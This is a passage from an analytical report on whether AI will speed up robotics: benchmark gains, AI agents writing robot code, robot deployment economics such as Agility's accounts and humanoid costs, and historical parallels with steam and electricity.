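| OpenAI Astra | 46.1 (GPT-6) | 71.0 (GPT-6.2) |
| OpenAI Sol | 33.1 (GPT-6.1) | 53.7 (GPT-6.2) |
| Claude Fable | 29.1 (5.1) | 57.5 (5.2) |

Astra gained 25 points in under three months, and Fable's score nearly doubled. Robot models rarely improve that fast on a fixed test. The models completed almost no dishes or laundry tasks, so completed tasks of those kinds explain hardly any of the gains.

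The models also avoided grasping where they could. Laurente-Ticong reports that in every successful attempt at moving a box to a shelf, the robot pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers around it. This is a sensible way to work around a weak grip, but it wouldn't work for a soft object like a sock. In a separate trial, seven of the nine models broke a fragile dish at least once, even though they had been warned.

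### Same model, better controls

RoboCurve found that changing the control software could make a general model perform much better without improving the model. It had Astra stand three bottles upright with real robot arms, then repeated the task with modified software. The new software let Astra change the speed of a movement and send several commands at once, so the robot no longer had to wait for a new response before each command. Laurente-Ticong reports the results.

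| Measure | Original controls | Modified controls |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average AI cost per attempt | $164.34 | $12.72 |

Ten attempts is a small sample, but chance alone would produce a difference in success this large only about once in thirty such comparisons. This result and the marker in Anthropic's tests suggest that general models score low partly because they are poorly connected to the robot, which engineers can fix quickly. These gains could come quickly and then stop once the connections are good.

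This is still far from useful work. The AI alone cost $12.72 for about four minutes, or roughly $190 an hour, and a person could stand up three bottles in a few seconds.

### Can reasoning make up for speed and touch?

The main objection to leapfrogging is that handling objects depends on contact, speed and touch, which don't come from better reasoning. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Understanding Robots that Astra won't take over robotics because it is too slow and doesn't react well to sudden changes. Astra is also far too large to run on board a robot, so a robot would need its own small model in case the internet connection failed. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, thinks a single large model could eventually do both reasoning and movement.

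Speed looks like the easier problem. Faster chips and better control software would both help, and a pause does little harm when a fixed arm is moving solid objects. Catching a falling cup or keeping a robot balanced requires quick reactions, so small, fast policies will probably keep handling these jobs for some time, while a general model does the planning. Google already sells this arrangement. In an example from Google's *Task orchestration*, the planning model puts a blue block in an orange bowl by calling ready-made functions that move the arm and open the gripper.

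Touch is harder, because a general model gets no more information from a camera than a robot model does. Brooks's argument about missing signals applies to general models too. A model can sometimes find a method that needs less touch, as with the box held between two palms, but the dishes and laundry suggest that this won't work for every task.

A general-purpose model could matter even if it controls robots badly, as long as it controls many of them. Phillip Isola, a computer scientist at MIT, argues in *Robot-Use Agents* (2026) that a model running in the cloud could control any robot with an internet connection and a suitable software interface. Engineers wouldn't have to build a separate model for each machine, and one update would reach them all. Isola accepts that robots controlled this way still perform far worse than dedicated systems. The approach would spread abilities across robots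 faster, but it might not make the best robots any better.

### AI as the robotics engineer

A general-purpose model's slowness matters much less if the model writes the robot's software in advance, because the finished program or policy can then run at full speed without it. This may be the most promising way to avoid the latency problem, and some measurements of how much time it saves already exist.

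In August 2025, Anthropic split eight of its researchers, none of them roboticists, into two teams and asked them to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. As Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports, the team that could use Claude took about half as long as the other. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, repeated the programming tasks with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, working by itself. On the four tasks that both teams had finished, the times were:

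- **Team without Claude:** 361 minutes
- **Team with Claude:** 181 minutes
- **Claude Opus 4.7 alone:** 9 minutes 35 seconds

The tasks included connecting to the robot's camera and laser scanner, which can take non-experts hours. An experienced robot engineer would have been faster than either team, so the 19-fold gain over the team with Claude overstates how much time such an engineer would save. Claude still couldn't get the dog to fetch the ball autonomously, because it hit the ball with too little control. A researcher with more robotics experience did program the dog to do it. The experiment also didn't test low-level control. The result does support the idea of help from outside robotics, since Ilie and colleagues say the improvement came from general progress, not a concerted effort to make Claude better at robotics.

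Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) went further in *ENPIRE* and had AI agents run experiments on real robots. The team, from Nvidia, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, includes both Jim Fan and Ken Goldberg. The agents first wrote software to reset the scene after each attempt and judge whether the attempt had succeeded, using human feedback and a few minutes of recorded successes and failures. Then, without human help, they read research papers, changed the training code, ran the robot, studied the recordings and tried again. When there were several robots, each had its own agent, and the agents copied one another's best changes.

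One task was to insert pins into holes four millimetres wide. A single robot and its agent took more than an hour and a half to reach nearly perfect success, while eight robots with eight agents took about 40 minutes. Xiao and colleagues report that this was faster than a leading method in which a person helps with the training. They also report 99% success on several tasks, but they count an attempt as successful if the robot succeeds within eight retries. If the tries were independent, a robot with a success rate of just over 40% on each try would reach 99%. Recovering from failure is valuable, as earlier results on long jobs showed, but factory operators would also want to know how often the first try works.

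Eight times as many robots made the work only a little over twice as fast. The agents spent more time reading about one another's experiments while their robots stood idle. The physical world also remained harder than simulation. All three AI agents tested could push a T-shaped block into place in a simulator, but two of them failed with a real robot.

### Does the work build on itself?

If agents can save what they learn and use it on the next task, early successes should make later ones easier. Wang and colleagues tested this on 330 simulated tasks, with agents that kept a library of code and notes from finished tasks. One agent, for example, failed all ten attempts to pick up a Rubik's cube and a banana when it had nothing saved from earlier tasks. An earlier banana task had produced a routine that found the fruit's long axis and pinched across it. With that routine, the agent succeeded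 in all ten attempts.

On average, the library added 12 percentage points for models that already succeeded on 30% to 80% of a set of tasks. It added 3 points for models below that range, which saved little worth reusing, and about 1 point for models above it, which had little left to gain. The library therefore seems to help most at middling success rates rather than make progress keep accelerating. Libraries also preserved mistakes. On the hardest set of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46.9% without a library, 42.4% with its own and 60.6% with one written by another model.

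General models may also help with the shortage of robot data. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent that did simulated arm tasks without human demonstrations. Its success rate approached that of robot models trained on up to 100 demonstrations per task, and reached 88.2% on the LIBERO benchmark after one round of human feedback. Engineers could use the agent's successful attempts to train a robot model that acts faster than the agent, which has to reason slowly. This would work only for skills the agent already has, and only if the simulation is accurate enough.

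Testing limits how much time general-purpose models can save. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that write programs for robots, argues that writing these programs is getting easier, but getting trustworthy evidence of what they do is still hard. In software, an agent can run a ready-made set of tests after every change. In robotics, somebody has to run the robot or build a good simulator and judge the result. One system that designs simulated training courses spends about $15 per run on its language model, but then needs about 24 hours on eight graphics processors to train robots on the courses. Automatic judges are also unreliable. Researchers tested thirteen on robot handling tasks, and the best had a balanced accuracy of 77%, where guessing would give 50%.

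If half the time in a robotics project goes to programming and half to physical tests, AI that makes the programming 20 times faster would make the whole project 1.9 times faster. Even instant programming would only double the speed. To do better, engineers also have to shorten the tests, with more robots, better simulators or agents that need fewer attempts. If tests took up only a tenth of the project, the same 20-fold gain in programming would make the whole project almost seven times faster, so the benefit depends heavily on how much of the testing can move into simulation.

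None of these experiments timed an entire robotics project with and without AI, from the first idea to a robot that works for a customer. There is no good evidence yet of a loop in which each improvement also improves the system that made it. Li and colleagues cite an October 2026 survey, *Who Improves the Robot?*, which found no independently verified case of such a loop in the robotics work it covered.

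## How much useful work do robots do so far?

Faster engineering matters to customers only if it produces robots they can use profitably. Sales figures are a poor guide to that, because a robot that is sold may only be used for dancing, recording training data or standing in a laboratory. Most robots that do useful work today also use little or no robot AI.

### Which of the world's robots are autonomous?

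Factories had five million industrial robots in operation in 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). But the definitions in International Federation of Robotics (2026) don't require autonomy. An industrial robot has to be an automatic, reprogrammable manipulator with at least three axes of movement, so an arm that repeats one weld all day without sensing its surroundings qualifies. A service robot only has to do useful tasks for people or equipment. The federation's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) gives the numbers for service robots and humanoids.

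| Type of robot | Sold or installed in 2025 | What it does by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial | more than 600,000 | Usually repeats a programmed path |
| Professional service | almost 250,000 | Often finds its own way around, but telepresence robots need a person |
| Consumer | almost 34.2 million | Mostly simple housework, such as vacuuming |
| Full-size humanoid (over 140 cm) | about 7,000 | Specialised jobs, often with a remote operator |

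Transport and logistics robots make up 117,500 of the professional service robots. Many navigate autonomously, so they are probably the largest group of working robots that use robot AI for anything harder than cleaning floors. Arms that pick varied goods out of bins are autonomous too, but the statistics don't separate them from welding arms. The service-robot figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers, and the federation warns that they don't cover the whole industry.

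### Who buys humanoids?

Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports that companies shipped more than 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. At least 60% went to entertainment, data collection or research, 19% to jobs such as guiding visitors and serving customers, 13% to manufacturing, and 5% to warehouses and logistics.

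So about 4,000 humanoids went to factories and warehouses in six months. If they all worked 20 hours a day at half a person's speed, they would do the work of 5,000 people on eight-hour shifts. The true contribution is probably well below that, since many of these robots are in trials. For comparison, the logistics company GXO alone has more than 150,000 staff, according to Agility Robotics (2026), one of its suppliers.

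TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives 19,100 shipments for the same period, with more than 70% in "industrial and commercial applications", whereas Counterpoint's service, manufacturing and logistics shares add up to only 37%. Most likely, "commercial" includes paid performances, which would make the 70% useless as a measure of manual work.

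Estimates for 2025 also vary. The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 humanoids (Ngo, 2026, *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*), while IDC (2026) counted over 18,000. IDC ranked the Chinese maker AgiBot first with about 5,200, but Unitree says it shipped more than 5,500 (CGTN, 2026). But the firms agree that few humanoids do manual work. IDC puts more than 85% of the 2025 deployments in performances, education, data collection and guided tours.

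Some of these uses earn money. For instance, AgiBot's small X2 is popular with Chinese companies that rent out robots for shows. Buyers of robots for data-collection centres are instead betting on the value of later robots. Government demand also makes sales harder to interpret. According to a Morgan Stanley estimate in Fortune (2026), Chinese customers ordered more than 2 billion yuan ($295 million) worth of humanoids in 2025, and many of the orders came from state-owned enterprises. A state-owned power company may buy a robot to support national policy even if the robot doesn't save money.

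### What Agility's accounts show

Most humanoid robot makers in the United States are private and don't publish their accounts, but Agility Robotics had to publish its accounts when it merged with a listed shell company. Agility's shares began trading on 5 November 2026. Its two-legged robot, Digit, mainly carries totes, the plastic boxes that warehouses use to move goods.

Agility Robotics had $1.8 million in sales and an operating loss of $140 million in 2025, according to Crowe's *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (2026). In *A Humanoid Robot Company Just Hit Wall Street*, da Costa reports that about 64% of the revenue came from related parties, leaving roughly $640,000 from outside customers. More than half of the total came from five robots bought by one of Agility's investors. Agility plans to rent out its next model for about $8,500 a month, and at that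 price $640,000 would pay for about six robots for a year. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was only $174,000, according to DonanımHaber's *İlk kez bir insansı robot şirketi halka arz oldu* (2026), which would pay for about three and a half robots for those six months. Either very few robots were working for paying customers, or customers were paying much less than the planned price.

Agility's Digit robots have worked for more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so this equals about 33 years of one person's work. The total is hard to reconcile with a report by Jacobs that Agility had deployed hundreds of robots, because two hundred robots would have averaged only about 325 hours each, or about eight working weeks. The total also doesn't show how often people had to help the robots.

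Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes at GXO's warehouse in Georgia since June 2024. If that figure was current in October 2026, Digit averaged about 165 totes per weekday across the whole site. A person moving one a minute would finish that many in under three hours. GXO still plans to use Digit at two more warehouses from early 2027. This plan is better evidence of value than the hours or the totes, because GXO has had more than two years to find out whether the robot is worth having. But the expansion would put Digit in only three of GXO's more than 1,000 sites.

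Agility's largest order is for its next model, Digit 5. An unnamed customer has agreed to take 1,000 robots for three years, for more than $300 million. The order depends on Agility reaching certain milestones, according to GeekWire, and DonanımHaber says these include the robot's speed, its uptime and how accurately it places objects. The order shows that a customer would pay about $100,000 a year for each humanoid that meets those standards, but not that Agility can build them.

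Amazon, an early investor in Agility, is also waiting after completing several trials of Digit. Agility told GeekWire that it looked forward to working with Amazon again once the next model was out. Amazon has already put robot AI to work without legged robots, using its Vulcan arms.

### Slow robots with real jobs

In May, a reporter for Understanding AI watched a robot from the Chinese company Galbot take boxes off a shelf in a pharmaceutical warehouse and drop them into a chute for delivery workers. Each item took about 40 seconds, which is about 90 items an hour, or 1,800 in a 20-hour day. Galbot says its newer installations are twice as fast.

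Whether 90 an hour is enough depends on how many orders come in. A pharmacy that gets ten orders an hour at night would gain nothing from a faster robot, and this one would save it the cost of a night worker. A busy warehouse would need several robots to replace one person. Galbot also has to train the robot on every new product, which it says takes five minutes. If the warehouse added 500 products a year, the training would take about 42 hours, which most owners could accept. Training would be much harder to manage in a shop that changed its stock every day.

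The Spirit AI humanoids that plug in battery connectors at CATL are a stronger case on speed, but CATL's speed and reliability figures don't show what the robots cost or how much help they need. Galbot announced its own successful test on CATL's lines in March, and AgiBot has groups of its G2 robots on lines that make consumer electronics and car parts, according to Counterpoint.

A few early robot services operate in homes. The Hindustan Times reports that Tau Robotics charges customers in San Francisco $60 an hour for cleaning by a humanoid robot. The company also gets training data from each visit, so it could consider the visit worthwhile even if it lost money on the cleaning. Robots can be profitable without full autonomy. Some companies already have workers in low-wage countries oversee small fleets of delivery robots. If that approach spread to other jobs, robots' economic effect could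 grow faster than robot AI improves.

### Why a working robot may not pay

Agility's prices give a rough idea of how much work a humanoid has to do to justify its cost. Renting a Digit 5 for five years would cost about $535,000, including a $25,000 deployment fee. Buying one would cost about $400,000 over the same period, including software and maintenance. The cost per hour depends mostly on how many hours the robot works.

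| Use | Rented | Bought |
|---|---|---|
| One shift, 2,000 hours a year | $54 an hour | $40 an hour |
| 20 hours every day, 7,300 hours a year | $15 an hour | $11 an hour |

These figures assume that the robot works as fast as a person. At half that speed, the same work costs twice as much. Agility says a rented robot can save a business about $100,000 a year. The rent is $102,000, so the robot would have to replace about $202,000 worth of labour. Even if it worked 20 hours every day of the year at full human speed, the labour it replaced would have to cost about $28 an hour. That is possible in an American warehouse that runs around the clock, but a warehouse with one shift would lose money.

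Charging time also limits how much work a robot can do. Digit 4 has to charge for one hour for every two it works, so it can work at most 16 hours a day. Agility Robotics' *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* says Digit 5 will run for 90 minutes on a nine-minute charge.

Agility, the supplier, also has to make money. It lost $2.7 million on its 2025 sales even before research and other operating costs, according to Krishna, in *Agility Robotics Becomes First US Humanoid Robotics Company to Go Public*. Black (2026), in *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype*, sees a mismatch between the rent of $100,000 a year and the $125,000 that Agility spends on materials for each Digit 4, but Agility collects the rent every year and pays for the materials once. Over a three-year contract, a customer would pay $300,000 per robot, more than twice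 the cost of materials. Whether Agility profits depends on the cost of assembly, repairs and support, and on how long the robots last.

For robots in general, McKinsey's Ani Kelkar estimates that the machine accounts for about $20 of every $100 spent on deployment, with most of the rest going to systems that protect people from fast, heavy equipment. If a safer design halved the other $80, the total would fall by 40%, compared with 10% if the robot's price halved. On Agility's price list for its humanoid, by contrast, the robot makes up half of the five-year cost of buying one. The share may be higher because humanoids need less installation work, or because the list leaves out what customers spend on fences and changes to their buildings.

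Safety is harder for robots with legs. Most legged humanoids have to keep balancing and will fall if their motors stop, while a wheeled robot that loses power stays upright. Agility therefore keeps its working robots in enclosures, away from people, which removes much of the reason for giving them a human shape. It intends its Digit 5 robot to work without barriers by detecting people and then avoiding them, stopping or sitting down. A robot that stops whenever someone walks past is safer but gets less done, so operators of busy sites might still prefer enclosures.

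Durability problems can take months to show up. After some Digit robots had been in use for a while, one leg began to fail whenever they crouched. Engineers found that a circuit board had been flexing with each step until crouching pulled a cable loose. Reflex, a robot maker in Brooklyn, wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends. A wire that bends ten times a minute for 20 hours a day would reach that number in about four and a half years, close to a five-year working life.

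Understanding AI cites Reyk Knuhtsen, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, who said in July that Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoids, can work for five to 15 minutes before it needs ten minutes to cool down. It is therefore idle at least 40% of the time. This is a big improvement on earlier versions, which could carry a small box for five minutes and then had to stop for 30 to 60. Because of these breaks, the G1's low price can't be compared directly with the price of a robot that works all day.

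### Will robots get cheap enough?

Manufacturers usually learn to make a product more cheaply as they make more of it. A learning curve describes this as a roughly constant percentage fall in unit cost each time cumulative output doubles. Cumulative output means every unit made so far, not the number made this year. If the cost falls by a fraction r with each doubling, then after d doublings

cost = starting cost × (1 − r)^d

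With a fall of 20% per doubling, the cost develops like this:

| Doublings | Cumulative output | Unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 80% |
| 3 | 8 times | 51% |
| 5 | 32 times | 33% |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 11% |

If each doubling of total production cut costs by 20%, a robot that cost $100,000 at the start would cost about $11,000 after ten doublings. The 20% is only an example, and nobody has enough data yet to give a reliable rate for humanoids. Early doublings are much easier than later ones. A company that has made ten robots needs to make only ten more to double its total. The whole industry had shipped something like 40,000 humanoids by mid-2026, so ten more doublings would take the total to about 40 million.

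Cheaper machines would help less than the table suggests if Kelkar's estimate applies. Ten doublings would cut the robot's $20 share to about $2, and if nothing else changed, the cost of the whole deployment would fall from $100 to about $82. For the total to fall much further, installation, safety and retraining would also have to get cheaper.

The average price of Unitree's humanoids fell 72%, from 593,400 yuan in 2023 to 166,400 yuan in 2025. If prices fall 20% each time cumulative output doubles, that drop would take 5.7 doublings, or about a 52-fold increase in cumulative output. This is possible for such a young product. If Unitree had made only 100 humanoids by the end of 2023, the 5,500 it shipped in 2025 would have been enough.

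But a shift to smaller robots could produce the same fall without any learning. Suppose a large humanoid always costs 600,000 yuan and a small one always costs 100,000. If a company sells only large ones in the first year and 87% small ones two years later, its average price drops from 600,000 to about 165,000 yuan, even though neither model has become cheaper.

Unitree probably shifted toward selling smaller robots. Its average price in 2023 looks like that of a full-size machine, while the G1, which now accounts for most of its humanoid shipments, is about four feet tall and weighs 77 pounds. AgiBot also sells mostly smaller models, with only 1,300 full-size robots among the roughly 5,200 it shipped in 2025. The shift to smaller robots may therefore explain most of the 72% drop in Unitree's average price. Working out how much it explains would require prices for the same model in both years,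 or for two models that can do the same work.

Production has become cheaper too. Ludovic Righetti, who runs a robotics laboratory at New York University, told the Hindustan Times that the equivalent of a humanoid that cost around $1 million in the mid-2000s now costs around $50,000. That 95% fall took about 20 years, so the price halved roughly every four and a half years, while Unitree's average price halved in just over one year.

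## Did early inventions speed up later ones in past industrial revolutions?

Whether early inventions sped up later ones in past industrial revolutions depends on what one measures, because steam engines improved, grew in number and made workers more productive on three different timetables. People who expect robots to improve faster and faster often cite steam and electricity as precedents. Economists call both general-purpose technologies because they spread to many industries, keep improving and prompt further inventions. If early breakthroughs in such technologies reliably sped up later ones, that would be some reason to expect the same of robots.

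### From Newcomen's engine to the Cornish engine

In 1712 Thomas Newcomen developed a steam engine that pumped water out of mines. Steam filled a cylinder, cold water condensed it, and air pressure pushed the piston into the resulting vacuum. Each stroke cooled the cylinder, so the next charge of steam had to reheat it, which wasted a lot of coal. James Watt's design, patented in 1769, condensed the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot. From about 1812, engineers in Cornwall, England, combined Watt's condenser with steam at much higher pressure.

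Engineers compared engines by their "duty", the number of pounds of water an engine could raise by one foot on a bushel (84 lb) of coal. *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) gives the duty at each stage. One horsepower-hour is 1.98 million foot-pounds of work, so duty can be converted into coal per horsepower-hour.

| Pumping engine | Duty (millions) | Coal per horsepower-hour |
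|---|---|---|
| Newcomen's design, before 1772 | about 5 | about 33 lb |
| John Smeaton's improved version, 1772 | 9.5 | 18 lb |
| Watt's early engines | 18 | 9 lb |
| Watt's mature engines | 26 | 6.4 lb |
| Best Cornish engines, 1821 | 47 | 3.5 lb |
| Best Cornish engines, 1844 | over 100 | under 1.7 lb |

The best steam engines improved slowly at first, then faster. Their duty, the work they did per unit of coal, took about sixty years to double after Newcomen's engine, then doubled roughly every 21 years between 1772 and 1844. That pace didn't last, and the marine piston engines of 1914 still burned about 1.25 lb of coal per horsepower-hour.

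Ordinary engines show much less acceleration. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2004) reports that they burned about 30 lb of coal per horsepower-hour before Watt, 12.5 lb with Watt's design, 5 lb in the mid-nineteenth century and 2 lb in the early twentieth. Each step cut coal use per horsepower-hour by a factor of about 2.5, and the steps took roughly 65, 75 and 55 years. That is a halving about every 50 years for nearly two centuries.

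Most users' engines lagged behind the best ones because the Cornish design didn't suit their needs. Coal was cheap in Lancashire, and cotton mill owners there cared more about steady, reliable power than about saving fuel. High-pressure steam became worthwhile for them only after engineers developed a better boiler in the 1840s. Physicists didn't fully explain why high pressure saved coal until around 1850.

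### How one invention helped the next

Watt's engine depended on somebody else's advance in metalworking. Newcomen's piston could fit loosely because a layer of water on top sealed the gap, but water would have cooled the cylinder that Watt wanted to keep hot, so he needed a cylinder that was very nearly round and straight. Smeaton had built a boring machine in 1769, but Grace's Guide, a reference work on British industrial history, describes it as unsatisfactory. In about 1775 the ironmaster John Wilkinson ran a heavy rotating bar through the whole length of the cylinder and slid the cutter along it. Watt wrote to Smeaton that the error in a six-foot-wide cylinder would now be no more than the thickness of a thin sixpence. The Science Museum Group's *Cast iron boring bar and boring head* says the success of Watt's engine depended entirely on this kind of accuracy.

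Wilkinson's machine clearly made Watt's engine possible, but this wasn't yet a loop, because the machine ran on water power, not steam. The advance Watt needed came from outside steam engineering, much as better language models now come to robotics from outside the field.

Machine tools came closer to a loop. The accuracy of Wilkinson's cylinders depended on the straightness of his bar, and machine tools in general pass on the errors of their own parts. A workshop with a more accurate lathe can therefore make more accurate parts for its next lathe. Rosenberg, in *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* (1963), argued that such advances spread because makers of guns, sewing machines, bicycles and cars all had to drill, turn, mill and grind metal. A toolmaker who solved a problem for one could sell the solution to the rest. Bresnahan (2019), in *Technological change in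 ICT in light of ideas first learned about the machine tool industry*, describes the result as a pool of knowledge that the whole toolmaking industry shared.

A well-known example of a tool that helped make better tools is the universal milling machine, which Joseph Brown of Rhode Island designed during the American Civil War. A musket factory needed drills, and workers were filing the spiral grooves in them by hand. Brown's machine cut the grooves, but it could also cut gears and many other shapes, so manufacturers that didn't make muskets bought it too. This shows how an advance in one industry could help others, but it doesn't show that each new generation of tools arrived sooner than the last.

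In Cornwall, the important step was sharing results. Cornish mines had to bring their coal by sea from Wales, so they were eager to buy Watt's engine. Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton built 49 pumping engines there between 1777 and 1801, and charged each mine a third of the money it saved on fuel. They also used Watt's patent, which covered every engine with a separate condenser, to stop rivals. They obstructed the development of Jonathan Hornblower's 1781 engine, which used the same steam in two cylinders in turn. The patent on Watt's early breakthrough thus slowed later ones for almost two decades.

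Watt's patent expired in 1800, but Cornish mine owners, who no longer had fees to pay, neglected their engines for about ten years. In 1811 a group of mine managers started *Lean's Engine Reporter*, a monthly report on the design and performance of each engine. Duty, the work an engine did per bushel of coal, then rose steadily through many small changes to boilers, valves and insulation. Richard Trevithick didn't patent his high-pressure pumping engine, and others copied it freely. Cornish engineers took out fewer than 2% of British steam-engine patents between 1750 and 1852, though Nuvolari considers them the liveliest engineering community in the country.

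Nuvolari gives three reasons why rivals were willing to share. Theory was too weak to predict how an engine would perform, so engineers learned mainly by comparing existing ones. Investors usually owned shares in several mines and gained when the whole district improved. Engineers worked from job to job, and good published results helped them win more work. The reports and Trevithick's engine appeared at almost the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from sharing. But the lack of progress in the decade after 1800 suggests that removing the patent was not enough.

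In the simplest feedback loop, steam engines drained coal mines, so miners could reach more coal to fuel more engines. This helped engines spread but did little to improve them, because a mine with plenty of cheap coal gained little from burning less. The pressure to save fuel came from Cornwall, where the mines didn't produce coal.

### When steam began to matter to the economy

Crafts used growth accounting to estimate how much steam added to output per worker in Britain. The method adds two effects, one from having more equipment and one from getting more out of it:

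contribution = (equipment's share of national income × growth in equipment per worker) + (industry's output as a share of GDP × growth in its productivity)

For railways in 1850–70, the first part is 2.1% × 5.9%, or about 0.12 percentage points a year. The second is 4.0% × 3.5%, or 0.14 points, for a total of 0.26. The formula also shows why fast growth can have little effect at first. Between 1830 and 1850, railway capital per worker grew by 22.8% a year, but railway profits made up only 0.6% of national income, so this growth added just 0.14 points a year.

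The last four columns below give contributions to the annual growth of output per worker, in percentage points.

| Period | Yearly fall in the real cost of steam power | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 2.8% | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.06% | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 1.2% | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 3.5% | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
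| 1870–1910 | 1.7% | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Added up over the years, these rounded figures imply that steam had raised output per worker by about 1% by 1830 and by nearly 30% by 1910. About four-fifths of the effect came after 1850. The real cost of steam power fell quickly with Watt's engine, hardly fell for the next thirty years, and then fell fastest with high-pressure engines.

The amount of steam power in use grew much more evenly.

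| Year | Steam horsepower | Water horsepower | Time steam took to double since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | – |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | 14 years |
| 1830 | 165,000 | 165,000 | 13 years |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | 11 years |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | 17 years |

Steam power doubled every 11 to 17 years throughout, with only a mild speed-up in the middle. It took seventy years to catch up with water power because it started so small. Its share of the economy was almost nothing until the 1830s and then seemed to take off suddenly, even though the doubling time had barely changed.

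Steamships show how steady improvement can open a new market. A steamship has to carry its own coal, so a longer voyage leaves less room for cargo. Marine engines burned about 10 lb of coal per horsepower-hour in the early nineteenth century, 5 lb by the early 1850s and about 2.5 lb by 1870. In 1870 steam was still uneconomic on voyages longer than about 3,500 miles. By the 1890s steamships could sail profitably from Britain to California and the Far East, partly because cheap steel had made their hulls lighter.

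Growth accounting doesn't show how fast Britain would have grown without steam, because investors would have put their money into something else. The economic historian Robert Fogel therefore thought that only the productivity part should count, which would make steam's effect smaller still. Growth accounting also leaves out benefits to people who didn't pay for them, such as manufacturers who could move closer together. Crafts thinks these benefits were negligible before 1850, partly because inventors had developed the main textile machines for other kinds of power. The benefits were probably larger afterwards, when better engines made bigger factories practical, so including them would shift steam's measured effect even later.

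### Britain's slow revolution

The early effect of steam was small, but the industrial revolution also included new ways of spinning cotton and making iron. If these inventions had strongly reinforced one another from the start, productivity should have surged across the economy. Crafts now estimates that total factor productivity, meaning output relative to labour and capital combined, grew by only 0.3% a year in 1780–1831 and 0.75% a year over the next four decades. Historians used to believe there had been a surge, with an older estimate of 1.3% a year for 1800–1830, until Crafts and the economic historian Knick Harley revised the estimates down. Over thirty years, growth of 0.3% a year raises productivity by 9%, compared with 47% at 1.3% a year.

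Nuvolari's summary of the revision is that productivity rose quickly in a few modernised industries and much more slowly elsewhere. Crafts (2004), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, found that technological change accounted for the whole acceleration in output per worker, once he included the effect of new technology built into new equipment. So inventions did speed up growth, and their eventual effects were enormous, but the change was gradual. Even a major advance in spinning machinery in 1790 was a poor guide to the national growth rate in 1800.

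### Why factories waited for electricity

Electricity spread faster than steam, but its largest effect on productivity also came decades after its first commercial use. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery the following year. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) reports that in 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machines. David remarks that an observer in 1900 might have seen electric dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

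*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains what changed inside the factories. A single steam engine or water wheel typically turned long metal shafts under the ceiling of every floor, and leather belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts and belts turned all day, even if most machines were idle, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room.

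At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and left everything else in place. In one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. In the 1890s some factories began giving each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft, which typically cut coal use by 20–25%. But fuel made up only about 0.5–3% of the cost of making a product, so even a 25% saving lowered total cost by less than 1%.

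Much larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. A breakdown then stopped only one machine, and managers could arrange machines in the order the work passed through them. With no shafts and belts overhead, they could also install cranes and better lighting. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported that factories often produced 20–30% more with the same space, machinery and workers. Crocker had co-founded a company that made electric motors, so his figure may be too high, but even a third of that gain would have been worth far more than the coal saved.

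Factory owners had good reasons to wait. If each machine had its own motor, that motor had to handle the machine's heaviest load, so a factory needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as with one motor per group of machines. Toolmakers also had to redesign machines built for belts. In 1904 one engineer called for a complete redesign, and a 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as a trend. Cheap power from utilities became widely available only in the 1910s. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, add that owners of working factories had little reason to tear them down, which delayed many of the gains until owners built new ones.

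The number of motors and the growth of productivity followed different timetables, as Devine's figures for American manufacturing show.

| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Output per hour of work (1899 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 |

Electricity's share rose by 28 percentage points in the 1910s and by 25 points in the 1920s. Output per hour rose by 12% in the 1910s and by 72% in the 1920s. Adding motors alone can't explain the difference, but new layouts and factories might.

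David and Wright find that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries, which points to a shared cause. They attribute the surge partly to electricity and partly to the end of mass immigration from Europe, which made labour scarce. After 1920, hourly wages in industry were 50–70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier. This gave employers a strong reason to reorganise work just as electric motors made it easier.

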